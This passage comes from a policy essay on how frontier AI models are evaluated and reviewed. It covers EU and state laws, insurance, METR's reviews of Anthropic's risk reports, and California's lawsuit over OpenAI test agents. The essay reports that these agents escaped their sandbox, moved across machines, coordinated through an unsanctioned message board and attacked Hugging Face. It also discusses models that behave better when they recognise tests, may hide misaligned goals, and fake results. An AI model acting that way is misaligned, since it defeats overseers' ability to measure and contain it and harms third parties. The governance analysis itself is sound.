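The developer then has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Of the instruments in the table, this one comes closest to providing a checker whom the developer neither selects nor pays. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, as much as the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum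 for a single violation would total over four years.

How useful this power is depends on whether the Commission can access the models. On 1 June 2026, nearly two months after Mythos launched in April, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model, according to PPC Land.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The framework must also describe how the company uses third parties, but a company that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement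 before passing the bill.

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, similar to the one in the FRONTIER Act. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. This protection could matter more than the fine, because an employee may know about test runs that don't appear in the published report.

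Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The FRONTIER Act has already borrowed much of the law's approach, including the published frameworks and the reports at release.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws rely on the developer's own assessment. The RAISE Act will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it creates an oversight office in New York's financial regulator.

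Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organisations (IVOs). A pilot could show whether enough qualified organisations exist, what they charge and how often they disagree with developers. Congress would need to know all this before making IVOs compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow such a pilot as long as it placed no new duties on developers.

### The case for audits, and who benefits

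Miles Brundage's non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wants outside audits to become normal for every frontier developer. It says auditors need secure access to a company's private records and systems, and that readers need to know how thorough each audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited scope and duration to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

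Grading audits this way would help with the problem Desai describes. Under the accord, a two-week document review and a year of monitoring with full access would both count as an outside assessment, but graded levels would let a customer see the difference.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, regards outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal work. AVERI agrees, but that description leaves open whose judgment prevails when the auditor and the developer disagree. If the developer can release the model despite the auditor's objections, the audit is only advisory. The Forum's members would be audited, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the final decision.

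Supporters of outside audits have interests too. Kahn reports in an article on AVERI's launch that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI systems. Desai reports that the company has since joined the American accountants' professional body in offering a combined audit and certification for AI agents, with new tests every quarter. Compulsory audits would create a large market for such products. Lawmakers should be wary when future auditors help to write the rules on who may audit, though these interests don't make the case for audits wrong.

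In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's voluntary approach to independent evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company remains free to change the terms of access.

### Insurance instead of a hired referee

AI Frontiers' proposal would use insurance to address the selection problem. A law could require each developer to insure against catastrophic harm before it releases a model. The insurer would examine the model and charge more if it was dangerous, or refuse to cover it. The developer could still choose among insurers, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be immune from most such claims.

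This works best for harms that an insurer can afford. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, for an expected damage of $200 million. If the policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on finding and removing the danger. Raising the payout limit would make no difference for a disaster that bankrupted the insurer.

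Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, but few such records exist for AI catastrophes. Insurers would have to rely on the same disputed evaluations as everyone else, though they would lose money if they interpreted the results too generously. They might also exclude the worst risks, as property insurers commonly exclude war.

Insurance needs clear liability as well, because a developer that doesn't owe victims anything has nothing to insure. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from its chatbots, Duball reports. He also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who considers "robust legal liability" essential, along with regulation and an end to the race between developers. A requirement to buy insurance would therefore need a law specifying when a developer must pay. The combination looks promising for accidents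 that cause millions or a few billion dollars in damage, but it is a poor substitute for inspection where the harm could be far larger.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

Critics of compulsory evaluation doubt that the tests are ready. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A law that named particular tests could soon require obsolete ones. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by letting each IVO propose its own methods and requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of any IVO whose methods become obsolete. But the Under Secretary would then need staff who know which methods still work, and the companies they regulate compete to hire the same experts.

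If testing methods are too immature to show reliably whether a model is dangerous, a developer's claim that its model is safe deserves no more trust than an auditor's. Immature methods are therefore a reason not to treat passing an outside evaluation as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason not to have outside evaluations.

An official pass could make matters worse if people relied on it too much. An assessor might examine cybersecurity but not biology, yet customers might take the certificate as approval of the whole model. Stating the assessment's limits clearly in the report would help, but many customers will read only the headline. A developer might also cite a clean report in its defence after an accident, even if the assessor never tested for the danger that caused it.

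Trump raised another objection, telling reporters that these models are very complex and that it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. Few people do have the skills. If every large developer had to hire an auditor at once, some would end up with weak ones, and strict rules against conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further, as they have in financial auditing. This is a good argument for phasing in the requirement and paying for training. It also supports starting with the few largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with IVOs.

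Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because a thief or foreign government could target anyone who can reach a model's weights or instructions for bypassing its safeguards. On-site review reduces this risk, but it also lets the developer control what the assessor can copy and check later. The FRONTIER Act requires restrictions on an IVO to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the IVO's report must describe any important limits on its access. The Act gives the yearly auditor no equivalent protection, so a developer could considerably slow that audit by citing security.

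## Whether the company-law lessons hold for AI evaluations

Delaware can let controllers act first and have courts review the deal later because shareholders can sue, judges can get the documents, and a controller who loses can usually pay. Gilson and Schwartz, who prefer review to bans, accept that review works badly without expert and efficient courts. AI evaluations meet some of these conditions better than a truck sale does, but they meet others much worse.

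### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) asked whether the law should control dangerous activities by making people pay for the harm they cause or by regulating what they do beforehand. He identified four factors that should decide between the two.

Two of the four factors tend to favour liability. Liability leaves decisions to the company, which often knows more about its own risks than a regulator does. It also costs little to administer until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. The other two factors favour regulation, because a company will spend too little on safety if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims might never sue.

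These last two problems compound each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer could pay at most $200 billion, its expected bill is only $200 million. If there is also an even chance that victims never trace the damage to the model or fail to win in court, the bill falls to $100 million. The developer then has a financial reason to spend at most $100 million on a precaution worth $2 billion to the public.

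For catastrophic risks, I think Shavell's list favours acting in advance. Developers know more than regulators, but there are so few frontier developers that checking them all would cost little compared with the harm at stake. For harms that are smaller and easier to trace, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files, liability should work reasonably well.

However, after-the-fact review differs somewhat from liability. A court would usually hear James's case after Buyer had overpaid, whereas a reviewer can examine a developer's evaluation as soon as it is finished, which may be long before the model hurts anyone. This kind of review resembles an inspection, and it doesn't depend on the developer being able to pay for a disaster.

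### Finding out what the developer did

AI reviewers have one advantage over judges. The judge in *Weinberger* had to imagine how the bargaining would have gone if UOP's shareholders had known about Signal's study. An AI reviewer who suspects that a developer skipped a test can run it. If the developer saves an exact copy of the model, with the instructions, tools and logs from the original test, a reviewer can repeat that test months later.

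Reviewing evaluations afterward only helps if the developer keeps everything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A group of 15 state attorneys general then told OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A law that relied on review would have to require developers to preserve materials at all times, because they could otherwise delete an embarrassing snapshot of a model before anyone asked for it.

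If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test won't correct the result. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of about 1.1% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1%). Running the test 10,000 more times would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%, and an independent assessor using the same test would get about the same result. Company law has no equivalent problem, because appraising an asset such as a truck doesn't change its value.

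### What outside reviews have found

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of developers' own assessments. METR (2025) first reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. In 2026 it reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the model's sabotage risk, and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers whether the model could take over scientific research. After the Hugging Face attack, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

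| What METR reviewed | What it could examine | Timing | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Published October 2025 | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Report dated 11 February 2026, review published 12 March | Risk very low but not negligible, with several weak supporting claims |
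| Section on automated research | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, correspondence | 6 March to 27 April 2026, published 8 May | Risk very low, but the report's evidence did not establish it |
| Hugging Face attack | Work by three people at OpenAI's offices | Six days in total, published 26 August 2026 | Hundreds of agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board |

The review of automated research is the best example of what access can achieve. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 45% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero.

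Five of the 16 at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify what they had meant, but not with those who had given the reassuring answer. This is like rechecking only the test results one dislikes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant error in how Anthropic had presented its evidence, and expected the company to correct it. The mistake was small, but readers of the public report could not have discovered it.

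METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

In the sabotage review, private answers settled some of METR's doubts but also revealed that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, and that one published test of the model's ability to act covertly had methodological problems. METR was most worried about the model recognizing when it was being tested. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

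METR's pilot study has since shown that competitors will give the same reviewer access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did so. Outside reviews and official investigations have also reported weaknesses in how developers monitor their own AI agents.

All this depended on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic could veto publication of the review of automated research, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026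 risk report but had not.

Six days is also a short time to explain an attack that lasted two and a half days. According to The Decoder, METR called for outside investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and for them to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

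### Nothing to compare the answer with

METR had no market price to check its judgement against, so it relied partly on Opus 4.6's record since release. METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident in its judgement about sabotage if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anyone who has to decide before release can't use that evidence, because it doesn't exist yet. It also provides little information about rare disasters. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month has a 97% chance of causing none in its first three months.

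Courts do have another benchmark, which is what a reasonable company would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs didn't carry one. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A judge could similarly ask whether a developer skipped a test that would have cost $1 million and might have prevented $1 billion of harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards may already carry some legal weight in this way. The reasonable-company benchmark would help when a developer skipped a test, but much less in disputes over how to interpret a test it did run.

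### Reviewers who are good enough and fast enough

METR's review took two months, compared with five years for *Weinberger*, but it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It did not apply to Mythos, a much stronger model that Anthropic had launched before METR published the review in May. A careful review of an earlier model can still help improve the next assessment, but it can't be used to decide whether to release a new one.

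Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They also consider the two highest of their four levels of assurance unachievable for now, so auditors still have to take some things on trust.

AI has no equivalent of Delaware's specialist judges, because most people with the relevant experience work for the developers. METR did not investigate whether Anthropic's argument held for biology or cybersecurity, because it lacked the expertise. A reviewer can hire people from the developers, but those people may have friends there, own shares or hope to go back.

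### What California's lawsuit can examine

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure accurately how well they could hack. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face.

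California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and that its testing is a public nuisance.

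The court can therefore examine how OpenAI ran its tests and whether it described its safeguards truthfully, and it can order the company to change its practices. But neither claim requires a judge to decide whether OpenAI scored a model correctly or should have released it. The court could rule either way without reviewing any safety findings, so a win for OpenAI would not show that its published evaluations were good.

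California's frontier AI law is of little use here. KQED reports that the law requires developers to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. So the state had to rely on older, more general laws.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, but admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two figures may not count the same things. Still, an official with legal powers evidently learned something that the company had not disclosed in its public reports.

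OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The fines might be trivial. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total enormous. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but it would be hard to calculate how much profit came from a test that went wrong.

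Private groups are in a weaker position than the state because, unlike Bonta, they have to show that they lost money or property to sue under the same unfair competition law. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under that law, seeking court orders to stop the companies' allegedly dangerous conduct (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Weinberger could sue because he had owned shares in UOP, but a person whom a future model might harm owns nothing comparable.

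### People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike investors in a controlled company, Hugging Face had not agreed to the risk from OpenAI's test, and neither had the customers whose five datasets the agents accessed. A business that reads a system card and decides to use the model can accept the risk to itself, but not the risk of an epidemic for its neighbours.

This leaves nobody who could vote in the way outside shareholders do. A regulator could stand in for the public, but people control a regulator far less than shareholders control their own votes. A similar difficulty arises in trust law when a beneficiary is a child, and the law then either requires a court's permission or forbids the transaction.

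Compensation may not repair the harm afterwards either. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the industry could pay. American law caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain, which gets money to victims quickly but doesn't reduce the damage. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned investors in its November 2026 share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

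A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within minutes, so a reviewer who finds a fault a week after launch can still prevent most of the harm. But nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The case for requiring an outside evaluation before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

### Ten dangerous models

The choice between a ban and review depends partly on how much better insiders are at finding dangers and how often they suppress what they find. The figures below are invented to show how these two factors interact.

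Suppose developers build ten dangerous models. Insiders can detect the danger in nine of them but suppress 30% of what they detect, either deliberately or by talking themselves out of an unwelcome result. Outsiders suppress nothing but detect the danger in only seven.

- **Ban.** Only outsiders test, and they catch 7 of the ten.
- **Self-evaluation without review.** Insiders report 9 × 0.7 = 6.3.
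- **Self-evaluation with review.** If the prospect of review halves suppression to 15%, insiders report 9 × 0.85 = 7.65.

With these figures, a ban is better than trusting developers, but review is better than a ban if it prevents more than about 26% of suppression. At that threshold, insiders suppress 22% of their detections and report seven dangerous models, the same number that outsiders would find.

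The result is sensitive to how good the outsiders are.

| Outsiders' detection rate | Dangerous models a ban catches | Share of suppression that review must prevent to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | None |
| 70% | 7 | 26% |
| 80% | 8 | 63% |
| 90% | 9 | 100% |

If outsiders had the same access and skill as insiders, review could never do better than a ban. Anything that helps outside assessors, such as access to training records, also strengthens the case for putting them in charge. No study has measured either rate for AI developers. Misreporting fell sharply under Gujarat's reforms, but the reports there came from outside auditors whom the plants no longer chose.

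Reviewed insiders and independent outsiders could instead both test every model. If either group can raise the alarm, a dangerous model gets through only when both fail to report it. Insiders fail to report 23.5% of dangerous models, and outsiders miss 30%. If these errors are unrelated, both groups fail about 0.235 × 0.3 = 7% of the time, so together they catch about 9.3 of the ten dangerous models.

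Insiders' and outsiders' errors are probably related, because a model that recognises tests may fool both groups. Suppose outsiders also miss the one model that insiders can't detect, but still find seven of the other nine. The combined total then falls to about 8.7. It falls further if developers mainly suppress findings they expect outsiders to miss. In the worst case, outsiders find only dangers that insiders have already reported, and the total is 7.65, no better than with review alone. Outsiders add most when they use different methods from the developer and when the developer can't predict what they will look for.

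Adding a second tester also produces more false alarms. If there are also 90 safe models, and each tester wrongly blocks 5% of them, one tester would block 4.5 safe models on average and two would block nearly nine. How much this matters depends on how long a mistaken block lasts and how easily the developer can appeal.

The obvious objection to a ban is that it excludes the people who know the model best. In this example, two of the nine dangers they could have found would be missed without them. Supporters of a ban can answer that outsiders know less partly because developers decide how much access to give them. A law that forced developers to open their records might close much of the gap, but it would not close all of it, because some knowledge comes from having trained the model and watched what went wrong.

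Saved models let a reviewer check more than the developer's account, and a review can begin before release. This weakens critics' objections that the developer supplies the evidence against itself and that a reviewer may arrive after the damage. The 26% figure is harder to answer. Review prevents suppression only if developers expect to be caught and to suffer for it, and the sums in the California case don't yet look large enough for a company of OpenAI's size to fear.

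### Delaware's six conditions for a developer's evaluation

Delaware's six conditions for lighter review can be restated as requirements that a developer would have to meet before anyone trusted its evaluation. METR's review of the section on automated research was more thorough than most outside checks, so it is a useful test of how far current practice falls short.

| Delaware's condition | Requirement for an AI evaluation | METR's review |
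|---|---|---|
| Both approvals required from the start | Before final testing, the developer fixes the tests and limits and makes release depend on consent from an outside assessor and a public authority | Not met: the model was already public |
| Independent committee | No assessor has financial or career ties to the developer, which cannot choose or dismiss them | Partly met: METR was a separate body but relied on Anthropic for access |
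| Own advisers and power to say no | The assessor picks its own tests, runs the model itself and can stop the release | Not met |
| Due care over the price | The assessor tries hard to draw out dangerous abilities and has enough time and records | Largely met for a review of a written report |
| Informed vote | The public authority sees every result, including abandoned runs and changed answers | Partly met: METR saw unpublished evidence, but only summaries of some of it |
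| No coercion | The developer cannot punish a refusal by withdrawing access, money or future work | No sign of coercion, but Anthropic could veto publication |

These gaps show that a developer shouldn't get a Delaware-style reward, such as protection from lawsuits, merely for inviting a good reviewer. They aren't a criticism of METR's work, because METR never claimed to be giving this kind of approval.

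The first requirement does the most to stop a developer from choosing convenient tests. The developer would have to commit in advance to the number of runs, the pass mark, and what would justify repeating a run. Otherwise, it could wait to commit until it knew the model would pass.

An evaluator's independence depends on who controls the computers and model access, as well as who signs the report. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. An assessor in that position resembles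 a special committee of a company's board that has to use the controlling shareholder's bankers.

Some of these protections could work inside a company. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the group that advised on dangerous capabilities, and that its members had no protection against removal. He suggested that the board ratify appointments, that members have secure posts, and that a separate fund pay for the work so that it didn't depend on the company's growth. Staff with these protections would probably suppress fewer findings. But they would still work for the company and might want it to succeed, and Caputo thinks outside regulation would remain necessary.

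The "no coercion" condition is the hardest to enforce. An assessor who knows that a refusal will end its access to the next model is under pressure even if the developer makes no threat. The law would have to guarantee that access, much as it would have to stop a controlling shareholder from cutting dividends after losing a vote.

### Letting developers test but not clear their own models

A split rule would combine the narrower bar on self-evaluation with a requirement that release wait for an outside assessor's finding. The developer would give the assessor all its results, and the assessor would run some tests of its own before deciding. The rule is meant to keep the insiders' nine detections while taking the final judgement away from people with a stake in it.

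Company law takes the same approach to conflicted people who know a lot. James may explain to Buyer's directors what his trucks can do, since nobody knows them better, but he shouldn't cast the deciding vote on buying them. The FRONTIER Act would be less strict, because a developer could release a model before an IVO had given its opinion.

The rule has a serious flaw: it may discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer that knows every alarming result will go to the assessor has a reason to run fewer tests or discuss them off the record. In the illustration, insiders might then detect only six dangerous models instead of nine, and with 15% suppression they would report 5.1. If outsiders also tested and the two groups' errors were unrelated, together they would catch about 8.5, compared with 9.3 when insiders detect nine.

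The law can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests and penalizing developers much more for hiding a result than for getting a bad one. A developer that reports a danger might face a short delay and a duty to fix it, while one that conceals it could lose the right to release the model. The law would also need to protect employees who report missing results. Even with these rules, a developer may not look for dangers it would rather not find, so the assessor must be able to decide for itself what to test.

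A shortage of qualified assessors could also delay every launch, and assessors might refuse approval too often because people would blame them for a disaster but not for a useful model that arrived late. A deadline would help, perhaps with a limited release to selected users while the assessor finishes. If the deadline passed, automatic permission would reward a developer that supplied its records slowly, while automatic refusal would punish it for an assessor's backlog. One answer is to start the deadline period only once the assessor has certified that the records are complete, and to let the developer appeal if the assessor unreasonably withholds that certificate.

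Even with these refinements, a rule about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A full ban on self-evaluation might not have prevented it either, since an outside assessor could make the same mistake with the same model. The rule would also have to cover risky tests and use inside the company, and someone independent would have to check the containment before a developer switches off a model's safeguards. Requiring a full outside finding before every experiment would halt research, but a separate check on the test environment could be quick and limited to the most dangerous tests.
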